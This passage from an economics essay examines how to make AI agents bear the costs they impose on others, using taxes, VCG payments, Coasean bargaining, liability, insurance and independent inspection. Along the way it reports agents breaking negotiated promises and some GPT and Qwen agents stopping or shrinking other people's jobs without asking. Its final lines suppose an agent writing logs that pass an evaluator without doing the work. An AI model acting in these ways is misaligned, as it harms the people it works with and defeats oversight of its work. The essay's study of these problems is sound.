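The second environment, Cleanup, is closer to a pollution problem. Agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they pick, but apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and cleaning brings no reward. With two agents, the planner brought the total reward close to the maximum. It also helped in a larger version with five agents, where a division of labor emerged. In one run, two agents only picked apples and were taxed heavily, one cleaned full-time and got most of its reward from allowances, and the other two did both jobs.

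Hua and colleagues prove that a planner that maximizes total reward approximates the best Pigouvian tax, but only by ignoring how the agents influence one another. Their definition of that tax can also make it too low, because it uses the loss in total reward when one agent departs from the best joint plan. Suppose a selfish action gains the agent 6 and reduces the others' reward by 10. The total falls by 4, so the tax is 4, and the agent still comes out 2 ahead. Pigou's charge would be 10, the full loss to the others. The planner may avoid this mistake in practice, because it learns from the total reward and doesn't have to follow the definition.

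The method assumes that someone has already measured the harm. The planner computes tax rates from a numerical reward for every affected party at every step, so a volunteer with no reward in the simulation has no effect on the taxes. To apply the method to the open-source example, the designers would first have to add the reviewers to the environment and score their lost evenings.

### Payments equal to the harm to others

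Another approach is to ask the affected parties how much each outcome is worth to them. The *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism* collects these values, selects the option with the highest total, and charges each party for what its participation costs the others. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, propose using it to control AI agents that act over many steps. In their scheme, each agent submits its values at every step, and the mechanism determines what they all do.

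Party i pays

(the most the others could get if i were absent) − (what the others get now)

In one of their examples, a factory can make one unit of a product in each of two periods. Three agents want one unit each and value it at 100, 80 and 60. The third agent arrives only in time for the second period. The mechanism gives the units to the first two agents.

| Agent | Value of a unit | Others' total if absent | Others' total now | Payment | Net gain |
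|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 80 + 60 = 140 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Second | 80 | 100 + 60 = 160 | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Third | 60 | 100 + 80 = 180 | 180 | 0 | 0 |

If either winner had not taken part, the third agent would have received a unit worth 60. Each winner therefore pays 60, the harm it does to the third agent. That figure came from the third agent's own report, so no regulator had to estimate it.

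Ng and colleagues prove that honest reporting is in each agent's interest if the others are honest too, but their proof assumes that the agents fully understand their environment. Ng and colleagues also describe ways for agents to learn what they don't know, and cite earlier work showing that truthfulness is harder to achieve when agents are still learning their own values.

The agents also have to calculate their values in the same way. In another example, two agents want a treasure that is worth 100 to one and 90 to the other. The first foresees that it would have to pay 90 and reports only its net gain of 10. The second doesn't think ahead and reports 90. The treasure then goes to the second agent, even though the first values it more.

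More strangely, when applied to the open-source project, the mechanism charges the reviewers as well as the agent. Suppose an accepted change is worth 1,000 to the principal. After the computing bill, plan A is worth 870 to the agent's side and plan B is worth 890. The reviewers lose 5 under plan A and 60 under plan B, so the mechanism chooses A. The agent pays 5 for the harm it still does to the reviewers. The reviewers pay 20 because, without them, the mechanism would have chosen plan B, which is worth 20 more to the agent's side.

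This second payment keeps the reviewers from exaggerating, because they would not pay 20 to prevent plan B if it were really only 10 worse for them than plan A. But it also makes unpaid volunteers pay to avoid a burden they never asked for. The mechanism's guarantee that nobody loses by taking part doesn't help them, because it holds only when no outcome has a negative value for anyone.

Ng and colleagues find the same problem in an ordinary sale, where the standard payment rule makes an owner pay to keep something they already own. They propose two fixes, both of which need an outside subsidy. The rule treats the owner and the buyer as equal claimants, so someone has to decide separately who starts out with the right.

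## Letting the affected parties bargain

Once someone has decided who holds a right, the people involved can trade it. Volunteers who have to put up with half-tested code can pay the sender to test more, or, if they are free to refuse it, the sender can pay them to accept it. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) argued that economists who went straight to a tax or a ban had overlooked such bargains. Because harm is reciprocal, as with the paper mill and the hotel, he thought the aim should be "to avoid the more serious harm".

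### A rancher, a farmer and a fence

In Coase's main example, cattle stray onto a neighboring farm. One steer destroys $1 of crops a year, two destroy $3, three destroy $6 and four destroy $10. The third steer therefore adds $3 of damage.

If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, keeping a third steer costs an extra $3 in compensation. If it doesn't, the farmer would pay up to $3 for the rancher to keep only two, so a rancher who keeps the third gives up $3. Either way, the rancher keeps the third steer only if it brings in more than $3 beyond its other costs, so the law affects how much money each of them ends up with but not the size of the herd. Similarly, a herd of four justifies a $9-a-year fence, whoever has to pay for it.

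Bargaining can also lead to solutions that a charge on the rancher would not. Suppose a field yields $12 of crops, which cost $10 to grow, and the herd destroys $3 of them. A rancher who has to pay for the damage would rather give the farmer $2.50 to leave the field unplanted, and the farmer, who would earn only $2 by planting, would accept.

The same could happen in the open-source example, where plan A is thorough testing and plan B leaves volunteers to find the faults. Suppose the project could spend 15 on an automatic filter that cuts plan B's external cost from 60 to 10. Plan B would then cost 95 in total, less than plan A's 105. A Pigouvian charge on the agent gives the volunteers no reason to set up the filter, because they would pay for it and the agent's principal would keep the saving. In a bargain, the principal could pay them to set it up.

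### Sharing a gain of 25

Without the filter, replacing plan B with plan A saves the volunteers 55 and costs the principal 30, which leaves a gain of 25 for the two sides to share. If the principal has the right to submit half-tested work, any payment from the volunteers between 30 and 55 makes both sides better off. If the volunteers have the right to thorough testing, the principal would have to pay them at least 55 to give it up, and makes no offer because plan B saves the principal only 30.

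| Who holds the right | Payment | Plan | Principal's cost | Volunteers' cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | None | A | 100 | 5 | 105 |
| Principal, with a deal | Volunteers pay 42.5 | A | 57.5 | 47.5 | 105 |
| Principal, without a deal | None | B | 70 | 60 | 130 |

If bargaining is free, both assignments of the right lead to plan A, but the volunteers end up 42.5 worse off when the principal holds the right. They could lose more if the agent threatened to send something worse than plan B. Coase admitted that a rancher might enlarge the herd to extract a larger payment, but he thought this maneuvering before the agreement wouldn't affect the long-run result. His argument is less reassuring when a program can produce a thousand bad submissions for a few dollars.

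Coase went on to call the assumption of free bargaining "very unrealistic". People have to find each other, negotiate, write down the terms and check that everyone keeps to them. If ten volunteers each spend time worth 3 on this, the total is 30 and the deal is no longer worth making. The project is then stuck with plan B if the principal holds the right, but gets plan A if the volunteers hold it.

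Giving the right to the people who suffer the harm isn't always the better choice, though. If thorough testing cost 140 instead of 100, plan B would save 70 and do 55 of extra harm, so it would be better by 15. If the volunteers held the right, they would still block plan B whenever a deal cost more than 15 to make. Where bargaining is expensive, whoever assigns the right has to judge which plan is likely to be better.

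Maintainers' right to reject any change does little to protect their time, because they usually have to read a change before rejecting it. A project protects that time better by accepting submissions only from people it has approved.

### Why worthwhile bargains fail

Bargaining is harder when many people are involved, whichever side holds the right. If 50 volunteers have to raise 30 to buy plan A, each gains only 1.1 from it and may wait for the others to pay. If ten volunteers each have a veto, they can hold out for more. In the case where plan B saves 70 and costs them 55 in total, the deal collapses if each demands 2 more than their loss, because the demands then add up to 75.

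Two people may fail to make a worthwhile deal if they have private information, even when negotiating is free. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if each side knows only its own value, and neither can be sure that a deal is worthwhile, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. Suppose the volunteers' gain and the principal's cost could each be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The best voluntary procedure without a subsidy then completes a deal only if the gain exceeds the cost by at least 25, which loses about 16 percent of the possible benefit on average.

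One procedure that does this well has each side name a price. If the offer is at least as high as the demand, they settle on the midpoint. Each side shades its price to get a better deal. Volunteers who would gain 55 offer 45, and a principal whose cost is 30 demands 45, so they just agree. If the cost were 31, the principal would demand almost 46 and the deal would fail, even though it would have produced a net gain of 24.

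Bargaining also depends on what people can afford. Volunteers who value plan A at 55 but have only 20 to spend can't buy it. If they already held the right to it, they wouldn't sell it for less than 55. The outcome then depends on who holds the right, even if bargaining is free.

Some of the people affected can't bargain. A programmer who will inherit the code in five years doesn't yet know about the project, and people who will live with the environmental damage from computing may not have been born. A guardian could negotiate for them, but someone has to appoint the guardian and decide what the absent people would want.

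### What neighbors actually do

In the 1980s the law professor Robert Ellickson studied real disputes like the one in Coase's example, over stray cattle in Shasta County, California. Ranchers were legally responsible for damage by stray cattle in some parts of the county but mostly not in others. Ellickson found that the legal rule made little difference to how neighbors settled these disputes, much as Coase's argument predicts.

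But the neighbors were following a shared norm rather than bargaining around the law. They thought owners should control their animals whatever the law said, and they usually made up for damage with favors instead of money. Someone who ignored the norm faced gossip and then retaliation. This worked because the neighbors expected to deal with each other for years. An agent that sends one change to a project and never returns has no such relationship to protect.

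Another law professor, Ward Farnsworth, looked in 1999 at 20 American nuisance cases in which a court had granted or refused an order to stop the harm. The lawyers in those cases reported no bargaining after judgment in any of them. The parties often disliked each other by then, and many found it distasteful to trade such rights for cash. Volunteers might feel the same about selling their evenings. The sample is small and leaves out neighbors who settled before judgment.

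Large organizations are more willing to bargain for money. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, count about 280 licensing deals between copyright holders and AI companies by April 2026. One of them, between OpenAI and News Corp, was reportedly worth over $250 million. A tally they cite lists 97 US copyright suits against AI companies, which were brought partly because nobody yet knows whether training on copyrighted work without permission is legal. The licensing deals suggest that an uncertain right can be worth buying, if only to avoid a lawsuit, although Coase held that people can't trade a right until the law has established who has it. Individual writers and artists are harder to include, because negotiating with each one could cost an AI company more than the work is worth to it.

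### Whether AI agents make bargaining cheap

AI agents could make bargaining cheaper. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents may come to learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. An agent can also negotiate with many people at once and doesn't get impatient. Obadia (2026) goes further, writing in a program thesis for the British research agency ARIA that AI is already "collapsing" these costs.

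If each of the ten volunteers had an agent that cut their cost of the talks from 3 to 0.3, making the deal for plan A would cost 3 instead of 30, and the two sides would have 22 left to share.

The volunteers might still be worse off overall, because making negotiations easier to conduct also makes them easier to start. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. When AI makes it easy to write a tailored cover letter, employers receive so many that screening costs rise and good candidates become harder to find. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether agents will benefit people on balance and who will receive the gains.

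Agents don't automatically solve the problem of secrets either, since an agent that bargains well for its principal will conceal what the principal would accept. But an AI agent's computing bill is easy to verify. If the principal shows that plan A costs 30 more and offers it at that price, the volunteers will buy it whenever they gain more than 30. Every worthwhile deal then goes through, but the principal makes no profit.

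Agents also may not bargain as the theory assumes. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested two language models in an auction where the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to the bidder. One model did so in all 30 trials. The other usually came close but bid the exact value in only 3.3 percent of them. A three-party task succeeded only 4.2 percent of the time, too rarely to show much about bargaining in larger groups.

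### Contracts that agents write themselves

A negotiated promise has little value if the agent can break it. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether contracts help agents cooperate. Two copies of a language model cross a board of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching color for each move. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue. A player earns 20 points for reaching the goal, plus 5 for each chip left over, and nothing otherwise.

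On some boards, both players need chips from each other. On others, the stronger player can finish alone but the weaker one needs help. A player can promise to spend chips on one of the other's later moves, but nothing enforces the promise. Across six models, players broke an average of 32 percent of these promises when they came due. The rate ranged from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for a small Qwen model.

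The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the game, in one of three forms:

- **Coded squares.** The contract lists who pays for which squares, and a program enforces it.
- **Plain language.** The players negotiate over the same squares, but another model reads their conversation at each turn and decides whether the agreement covers the move.
- **Shared points.** A player who reaches the goal gives the other an agreed number of points.

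The coded contracts worked best. They raised the players' combined score from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. On boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal in 79 percent of games, compared with 61 percent without a contract.

With plain-language contracts, that figure fell to 46 percent. These contracts covered about as many squares as the coded ones, but both kinds usually covered too few to reach the goal, so the players still had to trade. Players with plain-language contracts made fewer trades and often gave the contract as their reason for refusing a trade.

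The boards with a stronger and a weaker player most resemble the open-source example, because the principal can go ahead with plan B whether or not the volunteers agree. On these boards, the coded contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68 percent, but the stronger player's score didn't change significantly, which gives the stronger player little reason to sign. A company that noticed this might tell its agent to refuse such contracts or demand more. The shared-points contracts show how that could turn out. On 39 percent of the unequal boards, only one player was due to receive any points from the other, and stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it offers gained an average of 7.4 points from the agreement.

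None of the six models was among the most capable in 2026, and newer ones may negotiate better. Real bargains face a harder problem, because a program can easily check who paid for a square but not whether an agent tested its code carefully. Careful testing is a noncontractible quality, and agents' speed at writing contracts doesn't make it any easier to specify.

### When talk is free but promises don't hold

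In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that some bargains would fail even if negotiation cost nothing. In their model, firms replace workers with AI, and the laid-off workers then buy less from all the firms.

Suppose each of ten firms can save 70 by automating one job, but the displaced worker then spends 100 less, and the ten firms share the lost sales equally. A firm that automates saves 70 and loses 10 in sales, so it gains 60 whatever the others do. If all ten automate, each saves 70 but loses 100, which leaves it 30 worse off than if none had automated. Even if all the firms know this and promise not to automate, each would still gain 60 by breaking its promise.

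The full model assumes that each additional job is harder to automate than the last. A firm acting alone automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its jobs, while the firms together would do best with (s − ℓ)/k. Here s is the saving per job, ℓ is the lost spending per job, N is the number of firms, and k measures how quickly automation gets harder. A group of M firms acting as one counts Mℓ/N of the loss per job, so it chooses the jointly best share only if every firm joins. A firm that stays out benefits from the others' restraint without giving anything up.

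Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that the obstacle is incentives, not transaction costs. That conclusion depends partly on what counts as a transaction cost. Coase included the inspection needed to ensure that people keep an agreement, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say a pact would fail partly because firms can't observe how much their rivals automate. AI agents may nearly eliminate the cost of negotiating without reducing the cost of inspection or enforcement. But even perfect enforcement wouldn't force a firm to join the pact.

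Rival firms lose sales through the market, so these losses aren't strictly external costs as defined here. But ten companies whose agents crowd the same test machines face the same incentives as the firms in the model, since each bears only part of the delay it causes. An agreement among the companies is easier to enforce, though, because the project owns the machines and can turn away any company that breaks it.

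### One agent for everyone

Coase noted that people can avoid bargaining by putting both activities under one owner. A landowner who controls both the ranch and the farm decides how many cattle to keep. This works only if the owner looks at the combined result. In the Soviet example, separate accounts for the factory and the fishery prevented that.

The equivalent for AI is a single agent that serves everyone involved. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared such an agent with teams in which each person has a separate agent, using 77 scenarios where people compete for a shared resource but could reach a sensible compromise. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5.

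| Setting | What the percentage measures | Separate agents that can talk | One shared agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | Value of finished work, relative to the best possible | 30 | 64 |
| Programmers share a release deadline | Value of released changes, relative to the best possible | 81 | 92 |
| Urgent patients need slots in a full clinic, with their details spread over several calls | Cases where the urgent patient gets a slot in time and the displaced patient gets a new one | 70 | 85 |

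In a fourth setting, where personal assistants arrange group meals and trips, the shared agent honored one person's special request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The separate agents often failed before they did any real bargaining. As teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. Some GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run. In the group bookings, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but the message had reached its context before the order in only 47 to 67 percent of cases.

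Easy communication is therefore not enough, but simple rules can help a great deal. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from any caller and book before ending the call, Opus 5's success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent. The shared agent reached 84.3 percent without those instructions. The researchers also reran failed group bookings. Opus 5 succeeded in 73 percent of these reruns when they blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46 percent when they changed nothing.

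With a shared agent, someone must also decide how much each person's interests count. In these experiments, the researchers assigned a value to each job, and the agents inferred the priorities from what users told them. A company and a group of volunteers might not agree on such values, and the volunteers would have good reason to distrust an agent that the company runs. They might prefer separate agents and a rule that the project enforces.

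## Assigning liability and inspecting the work

Besides relying on a project's own rules, volunteers may be able to use the law to claim their losses from whoever caused them. Nobody has to set a charge or reach an agreement beforehand. A sender that expects to pay for the volunteers' lost hours has a reason to consider those hours when it decides how much testing to do.

### Strict liability and negligence

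Under *strict liability*, whoever causes a harm pays for it, even if they were careful. Under a *negligence* rule, they pay only if they took less care than the law requires.

In the open-source example, a success floor of 0.95 lets the sender's agent choose between the thorough plan A and the half-tested plan B. If a court considers plan A careful enough but not plan B, the sender owes the volunteers 60 for plan B under either strict liability or negligence. For plan A, it owes them 5 under strict liability and nothing under negligence.

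| Rule and circumstances | Sender's cost, plan A | Sender's cost, plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 100 | 70 | B |
| Strict liability, sender always pays in full | 105 | 130 | A |
| Strict liability, volunteers collect half the time | 102.5 | 100 | B |
| Strict liability, sender has only 20 to lose | 105 | 90 | B |
| Strict liability, sender has 33 to lose | 105 | 103 | B |
| Negligence, sender has 33 to lose | 100 | 103 | A |

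Under strict liability, the sender chooses plan A only if the volunteers trace the harm to it and collect more than about 55 percent of the time. This condition is hard to meet because few people would sue over a lost evening. Even if the volunteers always won, a sender with assets below 35 would choose plan B. Under negligence, the sender needs assets of only 30 to choose plan A, because that plan frees it from liability.

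*Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, argues for treating injurers who escape detection and injurers who can't pay as separate problems. Earlier writers had tended to treat them as one, but a remedy for one can make the other worse. If the volunteers collect only half the time, a court could double the damages, and a rich sender would switch to plan A. But the sender would then need assets above 70, because it must have more to lose when it does pay.

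Negligence has its own weaknesses. A court has to decide how much testing was enough and whether the agent did it, which is easier if the agent keeps a reliable log. The volunteers also get no compensation for the harm that remains under plan A. That harm is only 5 per change, but 1,000 carefully tested changes would do 5,000 in harm, and the sender would have no reason to consider whether all 1,000 were worth sending. Strict liability makes the sender consider both how carefully to test and how many changes to send, which is an advantage when an agent can produce more work with almost no effort.

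### When the payer can't pay

A party is *judgment-proof* if it can't pay in full for the harm it causes. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000. Such people take too little care and take up activities they would avoid if they faced the full cost. For example, an electricity company worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

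In Shavell's model, as in the table, the level of assets at which a party takes proper care is lower under negligence than under strict liability. But the model treats care as effort that costs no money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when care costs money. An agent's extra tests cost money, so negligence may not have this advantage for AI.

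People with few assets also have little reason to insure themselves. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim.

Governments can make liability insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers a person with $100,000 who has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the risk costs the person $1,000 on average. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, which is closer to the expected harm of $10,000. The person also gains more from being careful if the insurer can observe precautions and lower the premium for them. A precaution that reduces the chance of harm from 1 percent to 0.9 percent saves the person an average of $100 without insurance, but takes $500 off the premium with it.

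If the insurer can't see how careful its customers are, liability insurance makes them less careful. Someone with full cover and a fixed premium gains nothing from taking care, whereas someone without insurance at least risks losing what they own. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently for this reason.

An alternative is to require a minimum level of assets, or a *bond*, which is money the injurer sets aside in advance and loses if it does harm. An open-source project could ask an unknown sender for a deposit of 60 and deduct the cost of any faults. A third party should decide the deductions, because a project that keeps the money has a reason to find faults. Bonds and asset requirements also exclude people who could do useful work. Shavell's example is a chemical plant whose accidents could cost millions but whose expected losses are about $100,000. Requiring the owner to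 have $2 million would exclude people who could easily cover the expected losses.

The law can also hold someone else responsible, such as an employer for its workers or a parent company for its subsidiary. This helps to the extent that the other party has assets and can control what the injurer does.

### Subsidiaries and toxic emissions

In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court made it harder to sue a parent company for the cost of cleaning up hazardous waste left by a subsidiary. FindLaw's *Supreme Court Issues Major Decision Limiting Liability of Corporate Parents Under CERCLA* explains that a parent is liable only if a court has grounds to disregard the legal separation between the two companies, or if the parent itself ran the operations that dealt with pollution.

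Some regional courts had already made it easier to hold parents liable, so the ruling changed the law for only some subsidiaries. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared the two groups before and after the ruling. Stronger protection for parents increased the subsidiaries' toxic emissions by 5 to 9 percent. The plants don't seem to have produced more goods, but they invested less in reducing pollution. *Discussion* (Sussman, 2019), a set of comments on the study, reports that abatement related to production fell by 15 to 17 percent. The increase in emissions came mainly from the less solvent subsidiaries, as the judgment-proof theory predicts.

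The study doesn't show that the old rule was better overall, since limited liability may also encourage investment and growth, as Akey and Appel note in a summary for the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2019). A later study found that each additional layer in a company's structure was associated with 39 percent more toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. That figure is harder to interpret, because companies with dirtier businesses may add more layers.

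A company could do the same with AI agents by running them from a subsidiary that owns little more than a cloud account. The *Bestfoods* rule may also discourage parent companies from overseeing their subsidiaries' waste, because a parent that takes charge of the waste risks becoming liable for it. Lawmakers should avoid creating the same incentive with AI agents, since companies that were liable only for agents they had supervised would have a reason not to read the logs.

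### Who answers for an AI agent

An AI agent is the extreme case of a judgment-proof party because it owns nothing. A court has to make a person or company pay instead.

Existing law already gives grounds for holding the principal liable. Agency law covers people who act on behalf of others, and usually involves an agent, a principal and the third parties the agent deals with. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of Air Canada, which was held responsible when its customer-service chatbot promised a price the airline didn't want to offer. The passenger didn't have to show who had written the software or why it went wrong.

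Desai and Riedl argue against applying agency law directly to AI agents, because its incentives and penalties suit people, not software. They would instead treat the law as a list of harms and look for technical ways to prevent them. One way is to restrict what an agent can do through APIs, the interfaces programs use to send each other requests. A shop's API could reject an order for 1,000 pizzas from a new customer, and a software project's API could reject a sender's fortieth change of the day.

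Desai and Riedl also suggest training AI agents to observe the duty of loyalty that human agents owe their principals. This would help a principal whose agent would otherwise serve the vendor's interests, but it wouldn't protect the volunteers, because a perfectly loyal agent would still choose plan B if its principal cared only about the computing bill. Desai and Riedl want agents to respect the wider community too, but that aim conflicts with loyalty in cases of cost shifting.

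Legislators have begun to rule out the excuse that the software acted on its own. A California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, counts software as a product. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects that injure people, damage their property or destroy their data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, and it probably doesn't cover a reviewer's lost time.

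Some insurers are reducing their cover for AI. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability cover using standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms. A small company with this exclusion has only its own assets to pay claims over generative AI.

Insurers can rarely watch how a factory trains its staff, but they could read an AI agent's logs or test it before setting a premium. The harder problem is that copies of an agent fail together. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 percent chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million a year and almost never more than $20 million. If all the companies use the same model and a single flaw causes all the claims, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but an insurer with $20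 million in reserve could not cover the $1 billion and would itself be judgment-proof.

The volunteers have no contract with the company that uses the agent or the one that sells it, so they need at least one of the two to be identifiable and able to pay. Which company the law holds liable first matters less, because the two already have a contract and can cheaply agree on who bears the loss. A user that sets an impossible budget should probably bear more of the loss than a vendor that warned against it.

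Liability can also stop useful work. Suppose a change to the project is worth 80 to the sender and 200 to the software's users, who pay nothing for it. Without liability, the sender uses plan B at a cost of 70, and the total gain to everyone is 280 − 130 = 150. Under strict liability, plan A costs the sender 105 and plan B costs 130. Both exceed 80, so the sender does nothing and the gain of 150 is lost. This happens because the sender has to pay for the harm it does to others but isn't paid for the benefits it gives them. When an agent's work would greatly benefit users in this way, it may be better for them to pay for part of the review than to excuse the sender from liability, since a sender without liability would choose plan B again.

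### Inspectors in Soviet arms factories

Courts usually act after the harm, and only if someone can prove it. Inspectors can find bad work earlier. The Soviet arms industry relied on them more heavily than almost any other.

*Quality, experience, and monopoly* (Markevich and Harrison, 2006) describes a case in which the head of a factory's own quality-control department refused to approve defective weapons without a written order. The factory director backed down, then fired the department head two months later.

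The army had no other supplier, so it placed its own inspectors in the factories. A 1930 reform defined their role, and later rules let them enter any part of a factory at any hour, see all the technical documents and refuse substandard goods. If necessary, they could stop production. Only the defense ministry paid them, and it forbade them to accept anything from the factories. By 1940 the inspectors and their staff numbered 20,281.

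Military inspectors were much stricter than the factories' own staff. In the first nine months of 1940, one munitions factory made 6.6 million shell cases. Its quality-control department scrapped 2.74 percent, and the military inspector then scrapped another 10.5 percent. At a gun factory in Tula, 3,000 carbines underwent 23,000 inspections in early 1934.

Factories resisted inspection. In 1938 a workshop chief wrote to the head of the secret police to accuse an inspector of sabotage, a charge that could be fatal at the time. Ministers asked the army for exceptions, including one for 200 unfinished aircraft. Markevich and Harrison found only one documented case of attempted bribery, although some files are still secret. *Plans, Prices, and Corruption* (Harrison and Kim, 2006) reports that defense factories also exaggerated their costs, withheld the evidence and refused to let buyers verify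 it.

Inspectors most commonly compromised with factories by holding fairly firm on quality but giving way on deadlines, and they often helped conceal delays. In 1944, an inspector and a factory director reported that the factory had fulfilled 101.5 percent of its April plan, though both knew the figure included work from May.

The quality of the weapons was mixed. The table shows results for one large tank factory.

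| | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted tanks with no defects (%) | 7 | 14 | 29.4 | 49 |
| Average defects per accepted tank | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Accepted tanks that needed retesting (%) | 36 | 13.8 | 4.8 | 4.5 |

Inspection may have contributed to the improvement, but so did experience, because the factory had only just been assembled from plants evacuated from several cities. The inspectors also accepted most of the defects they found. Across the industry, inspectors accepted 99 percent of the tanks that factories offered in July 1943, many after repairs. Technical faults accounted for 12 percent of all Soviet tank losses during the war.

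The inspectors compromised mainly because the army needed tanks and couldn't refuse them all. Markevich and Harrison describe the result with a small model. Each period, the army hopes for quality γ higher than it got last time, and rejects a share of the goods equal to β times the shortfall. The factory raises quality above the minimum it would prefer by α times the last rejection rate. Once quality settles down,

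rejection rate = βγ and quality = minimum + αβγ

Suppose the factory would prefer to deliver 60 percent of its goods free of defects, and the army always hopes for 20 percentage points more than it last received. If β is 0.5 and α is 0.8, the army rejects 10 percent and the defect-free share settles at 68 percent. Neither side gains by ending the rejections, since the army uses them to show that it cares about quality, and the factory puts up with them to show that better quality is hard to achieve. An inspector who never rejects anything may therefore have stopped asking for improvement.

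The army's inspectors also had a conflict of interest. They answered to supply officers, who had to deliver a certain quantity of weapons, rather than to the soldiers who had to use the defective ones. A company that has its delivery team approve an agent's work creates the same conflict. The maintainers or customers who have to deal with the faults should have a say in appointing the inspector.

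### Auditors in Gujarat

In many industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors. The Indian state of Gujarat adopted this system for polluting factories in 1996, with penalties on paper for false reports. A factory paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors evidently saved money by not taking all the measurements.

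Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a two-year trial with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
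- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, engineers also repeated readings at some of the plants that had kept the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Most of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

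| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit (%) | 73 | 39 |
| Engineers' particulate readings just under the limit (%) | 19 | 14 |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit (%) | 29 | about 5 |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported higher pollution under the new one, so better auditors can't fully explain the drop.

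Six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary). The reduction was clear for water pollution but not for air pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the highest readings are capped.

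The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues say this is because the regulator usually saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit. A plant slightly above the limit risked less from an honest report. Honest reports also help only if someone acts on them, and BP's executives asked for another budget cut even though its auditors had complained about the Texas City refinery.

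The trial introduced the first three changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Random rechecks would do little if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor, and higher pay would do little if nobody checked the work.

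### Inspecting an agent's work

An evaluator that a developer chooses, pays and can replace is in the same position as Gujarat's auditors under the old system. Even an honest evaluator that needs the next contract has a reason to test the things the agent does well.

The Gujarat rules could apply to AI agents with few changes. Developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would assign evaluators at random, pay them enough to test thoroughly, and have a second team repeat some of the tests. Repeating a test is easier with software than with smoke, which changes from day to day, as long as the developer keeps the same version of the agent available. If an evaluator could save $10,000 by skipping tests and a second team repeats one evaluation in five, the evaluator must expect to lose more than $50,000 if caught, or skipping tests would still be profitable. Random assignment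 would achieve less if only two or three evaluators had the necessary skills and access, because a developer could try to please all of them.

An AI evaluator would be cheaper, but it might overlook the same faults as the agent if both used the same underlying model. The agent might also learn to write logs that pass the evaluator's checks without doing the work.

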